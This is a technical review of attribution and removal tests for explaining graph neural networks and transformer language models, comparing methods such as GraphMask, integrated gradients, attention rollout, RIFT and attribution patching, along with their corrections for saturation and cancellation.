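| Bottom | 11.3% | 4.3% | 51.6% | 33.1% |
| Middle | 33.0% | 11.9% | 28.8% | 41.6% |
| Top | 55.7% | 83.8% | 19.6% | 52.0% |

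Removing the bottom layer did the most damage, yet integrated gradients and GNNExplainer attributed the least importance to it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the two methods are unlikely to be faithful here. The edges GNNExplainer kept support this conclusion, because they show the same hindsight bias as in the star graphs. The case against integrated gradients is weaker.

The accuracy figures overstate how much information each layer supplies. Removing all messages from all three layers left accuracy at 45.2%, but removing only the bottom layer's edges left it at 33.1%. Removing fewer messages cannot destroy more information, so at least 12 points of the second test's drop in accuracy must have another cause. The tests probably also differed in that the first replaced messages with GraphMask's constants and the second put nothing in their place. De Cao and colleagues also trained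 a version without any graph layers, which reached 51.2%, only 8 points below their full GloVe model.

Removing messages from lower layers may do more damage even if all layers supply equally useful information, because more of the model then has to process unusual vectors. In each layer, a gate determines how much of a node's old vector survives, and the model computes this gate partly from the incoming messages. Without messages, the node gets an unusual update and possibly an unusual gate value, so the resulting vector is unlike any in training. Vectors from the bottom layer pass through two more layers before reaching the answer scorer, while those from the top layer go directly to it.

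There is independent evidence, though, that the bottom layer matters most. De Cao and colleagues observed that the gates learned to keep more of the old vector at each successive layer, so later messages change the nodes less. The ranking of the three layers may well be right even if the sizes of the differences between them are wrong.

The second reason concerns the scores. Removing the layers one at a time cost 25.9, 17.4 and 7.0 points, which add up to 50.3, but removing all messages together cost only 13.8. Scores that must add up to a total cannot match effects that overlap this much. They can even put the layers in a different order. Let one gate stand for each layer, as in the earlier three-gate example, but with different routes:

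$$f = 4\,z_1 z_2 + 3\,z_3$$

Closing the bottom gate z₁ or the middle gate z₂ lowers the output by 4, and closing the top gate z₃ lowers it by 3. Integrated gradients give the three gates scores of 2, 2 and 3, because they split the credit for the product of z₁ and z₂ equally between those two gates. The top gate therefore gets the highest score despite having the smallest removal effect, even though no derivative has vanished. Ordinary edge gradients, taken with all gates fully open, are 4, 4 and 3, which match the removal effects.

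If only one layer's gates were moved at a time, as in the three-gate example, that layer's scores would add up to the change in the output score caused by silencing the layer. The WikiHop result is therefore evidence against moving the gates of all layers together and treating each layer's share as its importance. It doesn't show that gradients in general miss the bottom layer.

GraphMask's shares don't measure importance either, because they only count messages. A layer that pools context from across the graph needs many messages, while a single message may be enough to deliver the result. The close match between GraphMask's 51.6% and the damage from removing the bottom layer could be partly a coincidence.

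### Semantic roles

The semantic-role model needed far fewer messages. GraphMask kept 4% of them in the version with a recurrent network and one graph layer, and F1 fell from 87.1 to 86.6. It kept 16% in a version with two graph layers and no recurrent network, and F1 fell from 83.8 to 83.1. Agreement across seeds was 0.79 for the first version and 0.74 for the second.

In the version with the recurrent network, 88% of the kept messages went to words that the model labelled as arguments of the predicate. Most of the rest went to arguments of other predicates in the same sentence. Subject and object arcs mattered most for verbs, and noun-modifier arcs for nouns. Several common arc types, including those for punctuation and coordination, were entirely unnecessary.

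GraphMask kept 99% of the direct links between a predicate and its argument, such as the one between *makes* and *Sequa*. When the argument was three or more arcs away, GraphMask kept an arc on the path in only 21% of cases for verbs and 27% for nouns. Marcheggiani and Titov had found that the graph layer helped most with distant arguments. Both findings can be true, because the graph layer may improve the hard cases while the recurrent network handles most distant arguments alone.

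When the researchers removed all the messages from the trained model, F1 dropped from 87.1 to 63.8. Yet when Marcheggiani and Titov trained a model without the graph layer in 2017, it scored only 0.6 points lower on English. The recurrent network can evidently learn to provide most of the information the messages carry, but it doesn't have to when the model is trained with messages. The drop after removal measures how much this particular model depends on its messages, but it is weak evidence of how useful syntax is for the task.

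Unfamiliar conditions may have added to the damage here too. Marcheggiani and Titov ignored each neighbour with a probability of 30% during training, so their model was trained with some messages missing but almost never with all of a sentence's messages missing.

### Why small gates don't mean unimportant messages

The semantic-role model has its own gate on every message to guard against parser errors, separate from the gates that GraphMask adds. The gate's value does not necessarily measure how important the message is.

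Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped every message whose gate value was more than one standard deviation (0.07) below the average of 0.16. This removed 42% of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1%. GraphMask had removed 96% of the messages and lowered F1 by half a point.

The gate multiplies the message's content, so the gate's value alone doesn't determine what arrives. A content vector of length 10 with a gate of 0.08 contributes a vector of length 0.8, while one of length 2 with a gate of 0.2 contributes half as much, despite the larger gate. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the gates may partly serve to bring messages to a suitable scale. Like an attention weight, the gate value leaves out the content, whereas gradient × input for a message combines the gate, the content and the slope of all later computation.

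The comparison somewhat favours GraphMask, which learned a constant to replace each removed message with as little disruption as possible, while the low-gate messages were simply dropped. Each of those messages also contains a bias vector for its arc type, so deleting many of them shifts the receiver's sum even if none carried useful information about the sentence. Replacing the same messages with an average message would separate the effect of this shift from the effect of losing information. The experiment does show that a low gate value alone doesn't make a message safe to delete.

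### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the concern about integrated gradients on graphs, but none of the studies below repeats the WikiHop layer comparison. In the closest study, He and colleagues (2025) found that layerwise edge gradients resembled the effects of layerwise edge removal in trained networks, including networks for sentence sentiment. They took the gradient with all edges at full strength, so partly open gates could not weaken it. This fits the explanation that the integration path caused the problem in 2020. However, sentiment rarely requires combining facts over several steps, and they removed single edges instead of whole layers.

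In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) also trace the problem to the integration path. They argue that integrated gradients assume continuous inputs, while graphs are discrete. Their graph-based method identified important features better than standard integrated gradients on three real node-classification datasets.

GraphMask does not always outperform other methods. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods for graph networks, integrated gradients scored 0.84 and 0.98 on two tasks for the pertinence of the edges they selected, while GraphMask scored 0.31 and 0.38. GraphMask's results can depend heavily on how it is trained, as with the star graphs.

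Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, examine removal as a test and distinguish deleting an edge from setting its message to zero. Suppose a node averages messages from three neighbours. Deleting two of the edges gives the remaining message full weight, whereas setting those two messages to zero leaves it with a weight of one third.

They used integrated gradients to build one edge ranking for each kind of removal, then tested both rankings with both kinds. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and model that used degree normalisation or attention, the kind of removal in the test affected how the two rankings compared. In nine of them, the more damaging edges came from the ranking built for the kind of removal used in the test. For networks that simply add up messages, the two kinds gave the same result, as the theory predicts.

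This is a serious problem for tests that remove some of a node's edges, but much less so for the WikiHop layer test, which removes all the messages in a layer and so leaves none that could gain weight. Di Mauro and colleagues used synthetic graphs, molecules and online discussion networks, so the size of the effect in text models is unknown. They did not test a third kind of removal, GraphMask's learned constant.

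They also warn that both kinds can put a model in states it never reached in training. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) offers some evidence that this matters in practice. In that paper, removal-based scores sometimes got worse after a step that discards unimportant edges, and briefly adapting the classifier to the reduced graphs lessened the problem. However, the adapted classifier is no longer quite the model one set out to explain.

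One way to limit the disruption is to keep the edge and remove only part of what it carries. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does this for a graph network that processes a language model's written reasoning. Each test gives one type of edge a neutral label. Accuracy was lowest, at 63.0%, without the label for inference steps and highest, at 67.6%, without the label for comments on the reasoning itself. As in the syntactic model, some edge types mattered much more than others, but this test removes only the labels, not the messages between nodes.

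In systems that combine a graph network with a language model, the same information can reach the answer by two routes. *Ex-GraphRAG* (Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that gives a language model a biomedical graph both as text and as a vector from a graph encoder. Its encoder is designed so that the output is an exact sum of contributions from individual nodes. For a question about drugs that act on the protein MAPK1, three of about 200 nodes supplied roughly 60% of that sum.

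Kor Sade and colleagues then left only the 25 highest-scoring nodes in the text. The share of questions for which the system's first answer was correct fell from 29.3% to 21.2% when the system retrieved nodes several steps away, and from 28.5% to 25.7% when it retrieved only close ones. They attribute the larger drop to the loss of low-scoring nodes, such as drug classes and protein families, that connect the high-scoring ones.

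This result agrees with the WikiHop finding that intermediate steps matter, but it doesn't show that the scores were wrong. The scores correctly measure what each node adds to the encoder's output, but removing nodes changed the text that the language model reads. The experiment also lacks a comparison with removing 25 random nodes, which would show how much of the loss comes from shortening the text.

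*On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, deleting the text description of the graph and leaving the vector. With Llama 2 as the language model, effects specific to the graph vector then appeared on two datasets, WebQSP and SceneGraphs. With a Qwen model on a third dataset, ExplaGraphs, the standard system showed no clear effect of this kind even without the text, although its vector contained recoverable information about the graph. The models were not retrained without the text, so these results, like those of the WikiHop layer removals, combine the effect of losing information with the effect of an unfamiliar input.

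## Removing words from the input of transformers

The simplest removal test for a transformer is to occlude input words. The test requires no access to individual messages, and it can compare any two methods that give each word a score.

### Restoring and deleting words

In 2022, Ali and colleagues used two such tests to check whether freezing the attention weights and LayerNorm's normalising factor during the backward pass gives better word scores. Both tests swap words for "UNK", a placeholder for unknown words, so the sentence keeps its length.

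The restoration test starts with a sentence made up entirely of placeholders and puts the original words back, from the highest score to the lowest. At each step it records the probability of the correct class. The area under the curve of these probabilities is large if a few high-scoring words are enough for the model to reach the right answer.

The deletion test starts with the full sentence and removes words in order of increasing absolute score. It records the squared difference between the model's original output and its output on the reduced sentence. Here a smaller area under the curve of these differences is better, because removing words with scores near zero should barely change the output.

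In the sentence "The plot is dull but the ending is wonderful", a method might give *wonderful* a score of 5 for positive sentiment, *dull* −4 and *plot* 0.1. The restoration test puts *wonderful* back first and *dull* last. The deletion test removes *plot* early and keeps *dull* almost to the end, because the output depends on it. A method therefore does well on the restoration test if it finds evidence for the class, and on the deletion test if it finds words that have little influence in either direction.

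The table shows results for two sets of film reviews.

| Method | SST-2, restoration (higher is better) | SST-2, deletion (lower is better) | IMDB, restoration (higher is better) | IMDB, deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.673 | 2.16 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 | 0.738 | 1.04 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 | 0.87 |
| Frozen attention weights | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.911 | 0.77 |
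| Frozen LayerNorm factor | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.935 | 0.69 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 | 0.65 |

Ali and colleagues blame both attention heads and LayerNorm for unreliable gradient scores, but freezing LayerNorm accounts for most of the improvement in the restoration test. On SST-2, freezing LayerNorm's factor raises the score from 0.847 to 0.907, and also freezing the attention weights adds only 0.001. On IMDB, freezing the attention weights alone lowers the score from 0.920 to 0.911. Across the paper's seven text datasets, freezing LayerNorm alone gives 79% to 98% of the gain from freezing both.

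Attention matters more in the deletion test on SST-2, where freezing the attention weights in addition to LayerNorm lowers the error from 1.78 to 1.56, about 40% of the total improvement. But on two other datasets, one of tweets and one of dialogue, freezing the attention weights alone gave slightly worse deletion results than plain gradient × input.

For these classifiers, the choice between a distorted routing term and no routing term made little difference to the order of the words. The experiment made only that comparison, since frozen weights leave routing out, so it doesn't show that routing is unimportant.

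The tests also don't measure whether relevance is conserved. Multiplying all the scores in a sentence by 100,000 would leave both curves unchanged, because only the order counts. Freezing the factor in LayerNorm improved the ranking, so the loss of relevance there must have affected some words more than others.

### Following attention weights alone

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing messages back to the input words without gradients. The attention weights of a high layer are hard to interpret by themselves, because by then each token's vector contains information from many words. Both methods therefore combine the weights of all layers. They average the attention matrix W of each layer k over its heads and give half the weight to the residual connection:

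$$A^{(k)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

The identity matrix I represents each token keeping its own vector. Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Each entry of R is a sum over all routes from an input word to an output token, and each route contributes the product of its weights. GATT multiplies attention weights across layers in the same way to score edges in graph networks.

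Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow that can pass between a word and the output token. A route with weights of 0.5 and 0.1 contributes 0.05 to rollout but can carry a flow of up to 0.1. Routes that use the same connection share its capacity.

Tracing attention routes through the layers helped in the first test. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, for instance after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word with a placeholder and ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation with these results was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

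On SST-2, however, Ali and colleagues obtained restoration scores of 0.713 for rollout, 0.711 for flow and 0.712 for the last layer's raw attention, all far below gradient × input. Like GATT, rollout ignores what the messages contain and never gives a negative score. It also gives the same scores for the positive class as for the negative class. If *dull* and *wonderful* both receive much attention, rollout ranks both high, although restoring *dull* early lowers the probability of the positive class.

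The gap is smaller on the deletion test, which ignores signs, and rollout beat gradient × input on three of the seven text datasets. Rollout's low restoration scores therefore exaggerate its weakness at finding which words had any influence, positive or negative.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow only on models in which tokens can attend in both directions, and warned that both methods would favour early words in left-to-right models. Jin and colleagues confirmed this for Qwen3 language models in 2026. In 383 of 384 prompts, attention flow ranked the scored words exactly from earliest to latest.

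This happens because early words have more routes to the answer. If all connections have the same capacity, each position between a word and the answer adds the same amount to the maximum flow, so the flow grows in proportion to the number of positions, whatever the word is. Rollout grows even faster because it counts every route.

### Adding gradients or choosing one route

One way to improve attention flow is to change the capacities. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight and set negative products to zero. This product equals gradient × input for the message, so the capacities reflect the message's content as well as its attention weight.

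The optimisation also includes a term that makes its solution unique. Without this term, the same maximum flow can divide among the words in different ways, which leaves the word scores undetermined.

The method was tested on text classifiers such as BERT by masking the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the words and averaging the fall in the predicted class's probability. On SST-2, the average fall was 0.427 with the new capacities, 0.401 with integrated gradients, 0.371 with attention weights alone as capacities and 0.322 with rollout. Adding gradients improved attention flow on all five datasets.

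The benefit of adding flow to gradients is less clear. The new method led integrated gradients by only 0.005 on Amazon reviews and AG News, and on Yelp a version of layer-wise relevance propagation did better. Its lead was largest on IMDB, where it scored 0.498 against 0.371 for the best earlier method, which also uses gradients. But the classifier's accuracy after masking was nearly the same for both, 0.47 and 0.48.

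Jin and colleagues instead keep the attention weights and use only the best route. Their method, RIFT, treats each connection as a wire whose resistance is one divided by its weight. A word's score is

$$\mathrm{RIFT}(u) = \left( \min_{\text{routes}} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \frac{1}{A^{(k)}_{j_k,\, j_{k-1}}} \right)^{-1}$$

where a route visits position j_k after layer k, starting at word u and ending at the answer. A connection with a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the resistance, so one weak connection is enough to give a route a low score. Having many weak routes doesn't help an early word.

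They tested RIFT on four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In most of the 576 test prompts, the task is to look up a letter in a list of records such as "river: M". In the rest, it is to give a word from a Wikipedia paragraph. In each prompt, they replaced 12 words, one at a time, with words of the same kind, such as one letter with another, and measured how much the output changed.

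RIFT's average rank correlation with these changes ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Rollout, attention flow and plain distance from the answer never exceeded 0.37. On the lookup prompts, gradient × input ranged from 0.18 to 0.33, while RIFT ranged from 0.52 to 0.63.

The tasks suit a method that follows attention, because when the answer is a word copied from the prompt, knowing where the model attends is almost enough to know which word matters. On the lookup prompts, simply marking the words in the relevant records would give a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the other words, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. The experiments include no task like sentiment classification, where many words contribute and some oppose the prediction.

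The comparison also puts gradient × input at a disadvantage, because it measures the effect of swapping a word's vector x for another word's vector x̃, while gradient × input estimates the effect of shrinking x to zero. If x · ∇f and x̃ · ∇f are both 5, gradient × input gives the word a score of 5, although the first-order estimate for the swap is 0. Attribution patching applied to the word vectors would estimate the effect of the swap, but Jin and colleagues did not include it. The low correlations show that gradient × input predicts the effect of a swap poorly, but they don't show how much of the error comes from saturation.

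### New gradient scores for language models

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, keep the ordinary gradient but change the quantity it explains. A gradient attribution for a language model usually explains the score of one possible next word. Two of their three methods instead explain properties of the whole predicted distribution. All three have the form

$$\mathrm{score}_i = \left\| v^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \right\|$$

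where y is the model's final hidden vector at the position that predicts the next word, and v is a chosen direction. For Temperature Scope, v is the direction of y itself, so the score measures how strongly word i affects the length of y, which controls how concentrated the distribution is. For Fisher Scope, v is the direction in which a small change to y alters the distribution most. Semantic Scope uses the direction for one particular next word and is the same as the length of the ordinary gradient.

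The experiments tested six Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA) and the last word of a translation from German (IWSLT2017). They set the vectors of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of words to zero and measured the fall in the correct word's log-probability. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the best of the three scopes significantly outperformed both gradient × input and integrated gradients.

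Most of the new methods' wins were small. For Llama-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, the average fall was 1.32 with Fisher Scope, 1.28 with gradient × input, 1.19 with integrated gradients and 0.26 with random words. Comparing the best of three new methods with the better of two old ones also slightly favours the new methods. The larger result is that all these gradient scores did far better than chance at finding words whose removal matters.

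Gradient × input may do so well here partly because Liu and colleagues use a different version of it. They multiply each entry of the word's vector by its derivative and take the length of the resulting vector, whereas Ali and colleagues add up that vector's entries. Taking the length avoids the cancellation that LayerNorm causes in the sum.

Integrated gradients sometimes did much worse than gradient × input. For Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA, the falls were 0.69 and 1.56 respectively. Liu and colleagues trace this to the part of the path near the zero baseline, where the word vectors are close to zero. Gradients there are large and concentrate on the first few words, which language models often attend to regardless of what they are. Averaging over the path can therefore introduce errors from inputs that the model would never receive.

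HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues that uses second derivatives, reports much larger gains. Its score for word i is

$$M_i \left( \tfrac{1}{2} S_i + \tfrac{1}{2} I_i \right)$$

M_i is the word's share of an attention rollout that also accounts for the size of the value vectors. S_i measures the second derivatives for the word, and I_i measures how much masking the word changes the predicted distribution.

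The main test, Soft-NC, perturbs the input according to the word scores and measures the shift in the predicted distribution. With the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on a dataset in which distracting sentences separate related words. Integrated gradients scored 1.87, rollout 0.41 and the best earlier method 2.05.

HETA's gain is weak evidence that second derivatives help. I_i already contains the result of masking each word, which gives HETA an advantage in a test that perturbs words. Pramanik and colleagues found that removing any of HETA's three parts lowered performance, so masking probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

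Some of the reported numbers are also hard to believe. With Llama-3.1 70B, integrated gradients scored 0.13 and rollout scored −1.48 on all three datasets, which is unlikely for separate measurements. A second metric subtracts the share of attribution on an irrelevant passage from the share on a relevant one. The paper specifies that the shares add up to 1, so this metric can't exceed 1, but HETA's reported scores go up to 5.10.

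### How the replacement affects the result

No word in a model's vocabulary normally has a vector of zeros, so Liu and colleagues repeated their test with the vector of a padding token instead. The new methods still outperformed the old ones on the Llama and Qwen models, but the results changed considerably on the Gemma models. The table shows the fall in log-probability for two of the combinations, where larger values are better.

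| Method | Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA, zeros | Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA, padding | Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017, zeros | Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.66 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.67 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

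For Gemma-3 1B, removing the words chosen by gradient × input has about twice the effect of removing those chosen by integrated gradients when the replacement is zero, but the effects are almost equal with padding. For Gemma-3 4B, switching from zero to padding moves Temperature Scope from last to first among the four attribution methods. The model and the word scores are the same in both tests, so the change comes entirely from the replacement.

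The placeholders in the restoration test raise the same concern. At the start of the curve, the classifier receives reviews made up almost entirely of "UNK", which are probably unlike anything in its training data. Ali and colleagues warn that artificial sentences can lead to unstable predictions, although they say this about tests for gender bias and not about their own removal tests.

Replacing a word with another of the same kind avoids some of this problem but does not give a single correct ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same words twice with different random choices, the two rankings correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. A method that perfectly predicted one set of effects would therefore not perfectly predict the other. Differences between methods mean little if they are smaller than those caused by the choice of replacement.

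### Why a correct word score can hide a wrong route

A word's score adds up the contributions from all its messages, so it can be right even when a method gets the individual contributions wrong. Suppose a word contributes 3 to the output through one attention head and 1 through another. A method that swaps the two numbers still gives the word the correct total of 4, so a test that only ranks words can't distinguish it from a method that gets both numbers right.

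The tests also can't separate content from routing. In the question about Thorildsplan, deleting the word *country* could change the answer because later tokens no longer receive that word's content, or because a query changes and the model reads from a different place. The fall in the output would be the same in either case. Attributions computed with frozen attention weights leave out the second effect, so they could rank *country* too low. The text datasets Ali and colleagues used are a mild test of this omission, since classifying sentiment, emotion or hate speech involves no separate question directing the model to a particular part of the text.

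## Replacing activations inside language models

Replacing activations inside the model can separate content from routing, which deleting a word cannot do, because a researcher can swap a query without changing any value vector, or swap a value without changing its key. But testing each activation takes a forward pass, and the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

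With two forward passes and one backward pass, attribution patching estimates all these effects together. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between an activation's values on the original and replacement prompts, h and h̃. When there are several prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute estimates:

$$\hat c(h) = \text{average over prompt pairs of } \left| (h - \tilde h) \cdot \nabla_h f(x) \right|$$

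The absolute value prevents a component that raises the output on one pair and lowers it on another from getting a score near zero.

Researchers mostly use the estimates to choose which components to test. They rank the components by score and then run the actual replacement on the top ones. An estimate that is too high wastes one run, but a component whose estimate is far too low may never be tested.

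### Misses among queries and keys

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues looked for such misses in Pythia, a family of open language models, testing models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In some tests, they treated the query, key, value and output of every attention head at every token as separate components. In others, they did the same with every feedforward neuron at every token. To measure the true effects, they replaced components one at a time and reran the model.

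One prompt pair tests factual recall. In the original prompt, the city is Barcelona and the model must name the country. The replacement prompt changes the city to Beijing. The other pair tests whether the model tracks names. In the original, Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be *Jessica*. In the replacement, Ashley gives the drink. The output is the log-probability of the original answer.

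For the city pair in the largest model, many attention components with large true effects ranked much too low by estimated effect, especially queries and keys. Many of these components had changed an attention weight considerably. A saturated softmax would produce this pattern.

The correction for queries and keys recomputes the softmax, as described earlier. Keys are harder because each one affects the attention of every later token. Doing this naively for all keys takes compute that grows with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues use the fact that a new key changes only one score in each softmax to reduce this growth to the square, so the whole correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

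This correction accounted for most of the reduction in misses on the city pair. That is better evidence for saturation than the pattern in the ranks, because the correction changes only how the estimate handles the softmax.

### Effects that cancel

A component can also have direct and indirect effects on the output that nearly cancel. The direct effect travels along the residual stream without passing through any later layer, while the indirect effect runs through later layers that respond to the component. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, giving −9.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is a hundred times too small.

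Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time letting no gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, and combines the absolute estimates:

$$\hat c_{\text{drop}}(h) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left| \text{estimate for } h \text{ with layer } \ell \text{ dropped} \right|$$

If the same component is in a 12-layer model and its whole indirect effect runs through one later layer, dropping that layer leaves the direct effect, 10. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten drops gives 0.01. The sum is 10.1, and dividing by 11 gives 0.92. This is close to the true effect of 1 only by coincidence, since the result depends on the number of layers. But the component now scores about 90 times higher and is far more likely to reach the testing stage. A component whose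 effects truly cancel also gets a high score, but replacing its activation then shows that it was a false alarm.

The evidence for cancellation is weaker than the evidence for saturation. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that GradDrop recovered. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so later layers must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop also needs up to L extra backward passes, and it helps less when averaging over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tends to occur on particular pairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend using both GradDrop and the softmax correction for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

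### Bounding what is still missing

Neither correction guarantees that no large effect remains hidden. Kramár and colleagues therefore add a statistical test that doesn't use gradients. It replaces random sets of components, each component entering a set with the same probability p, and compares two averages for every component:

$$\hat I(h) = \text{mean effect of sets with } h \;-\; \text{mean effect of sets without } h$$

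If effects add up, this difference estimates the effect of replacing h alone. For each component outside the 1,024 with the highest scores, a significance test checks whether an effect as large as a threshold θ is compatible with the samples. The smallest θ that the samples rule out for all these components is an upper bound on the largest remaining miss, at a confidence level such as 99%. More samples tighten the bound. The test located the largest miss fairly early on a single prompt pair, and the bound kept falling on a set of many pairs with no large miss.

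Redundant components break the assumption that effects add up. Suppose replacing either of two components alone changes nothing, but replacing both lowers the output by 1. A set that contains one also contains the other with probability p, so the estimate for each is p instead of 0. This is wrong as an estimate of a single replacement's effect, but it is useful as a weak sign of a joint effect that single replacements cannot detect. The test still bounds only single effects, so two components that pass it could have a large effect together.

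### How well the plain estimate does

Despite these failures, plain attribution patching beat every other approximation in the comparison, including the random sets just described, fixed blocks of components replaced together, and blocks nested inside larger blocks. Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes each method needs to find and test the components with the largest true effects. Misses raise this count sharply, since a component ranked 50,000th takes 50,000 runs to find.

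When they required finding only 90% of the important components, the long searches for the last few were no longer needed, which shows that the corrected method had missed only a small minority. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two runs used unrelated passages of ordinary text and so differed in almost everything. They compared how the components ranked, not the sizes of their effects, so these results support using the estimates to choose which components to test, but not to measure how large each effect is.

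### One edge at a time

A component's score covers everything that later components read from it. Edge attribution patching scores a single connection instead. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at one receiving component's input:

$$\text{score}(i \to j) = (a_i - \tilde a_i) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}$$

where a_i is what component i adds to the residual stream and h_j is the input that component j reads. This works only when both are at the same token position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, extended it to messages between tokens. For a given head, sender and receiver, they define separate edges for the value, the key and the query. They replace one of the three, recompute the head's output z at the receiver and estimate the fall as

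$$(z - \tilde z) \cdot \nabla_z f$$

The value edge tests one message's content, while the key and query edges test the routing between one pair of tokens. The method recomputes the softmax, so it already includes the saturation correction. Because a head's output is linear in its attention weights, summing one key's edge scores over all receivers gives the corrected key score of Kramár and colleagues.

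Scoring each position separately also prevents a problem unrelated to derivatives, in which scores of opposite sign cancel when summed. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −60 and −45 at two others, the sum is −5, and the edge looks unimportant. For the name task in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues found that letting scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with only 3.9% between different samples of the data. In a task about plausible years, circuits (small sets of edges that reproduce the model's behaviour) needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness when positions were kept separate.

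### Errors after the patched component

Attribution patching uses the gradient at one end of the path from h to h̃, so it is in effect integrated gradients with a single step. Sarpong and Commey point out that it is as vulnerable to saturation as any local method. EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching, averages the gradient over several points between the two runs, moving all components together. Integrating separately for each attention head is more exact but requires much more computation.

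*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares this separate integration with a second-order correction, which adds half the curvature of the output along the patch direction. A multi-step version repeats the correction at several points on the path. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column shows results for the modified gradient of Edin and colleagues, which flattens the softmax during the backward pass.

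| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second order, 1 step | Second order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Edin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |

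On the name task in GPT-2 and Llama, following the path removes over 80% of the error. In Pythia, a single second-order step overshoots and doubles the error. The results for facts are harder to explain. By completeness, integrated gradients along the path from h to h̃ must reach the true effect with enough steps, yet two different approximations of the same integral both stop near 41% in Gemma. Their agreement suggests that most of the remaining error does not come from curvature along the path.

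Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinearity in the rest of the network. For feedforward neurons, the curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that local corrections are incomplete, and they count the one by Kramár and colleagues among them. But that correction recomputes the softmax exactly instead of using local curvature. Zhang and Wang's experiments also patch head outputs and neurons, which don't feed directly into a softmax as queries and keys do. For a saturated query, the problem is in the softmax that immediately follows. In the two-sender example, one second-order step recovers 5% of the true fall and five steps recover 95%, so the multi-step version should help there.

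A high ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate also signals that the estimate may be inaccurate. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had such errors. In GPT-2, the ratio correctly flagged a head that detects repeated names. This head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

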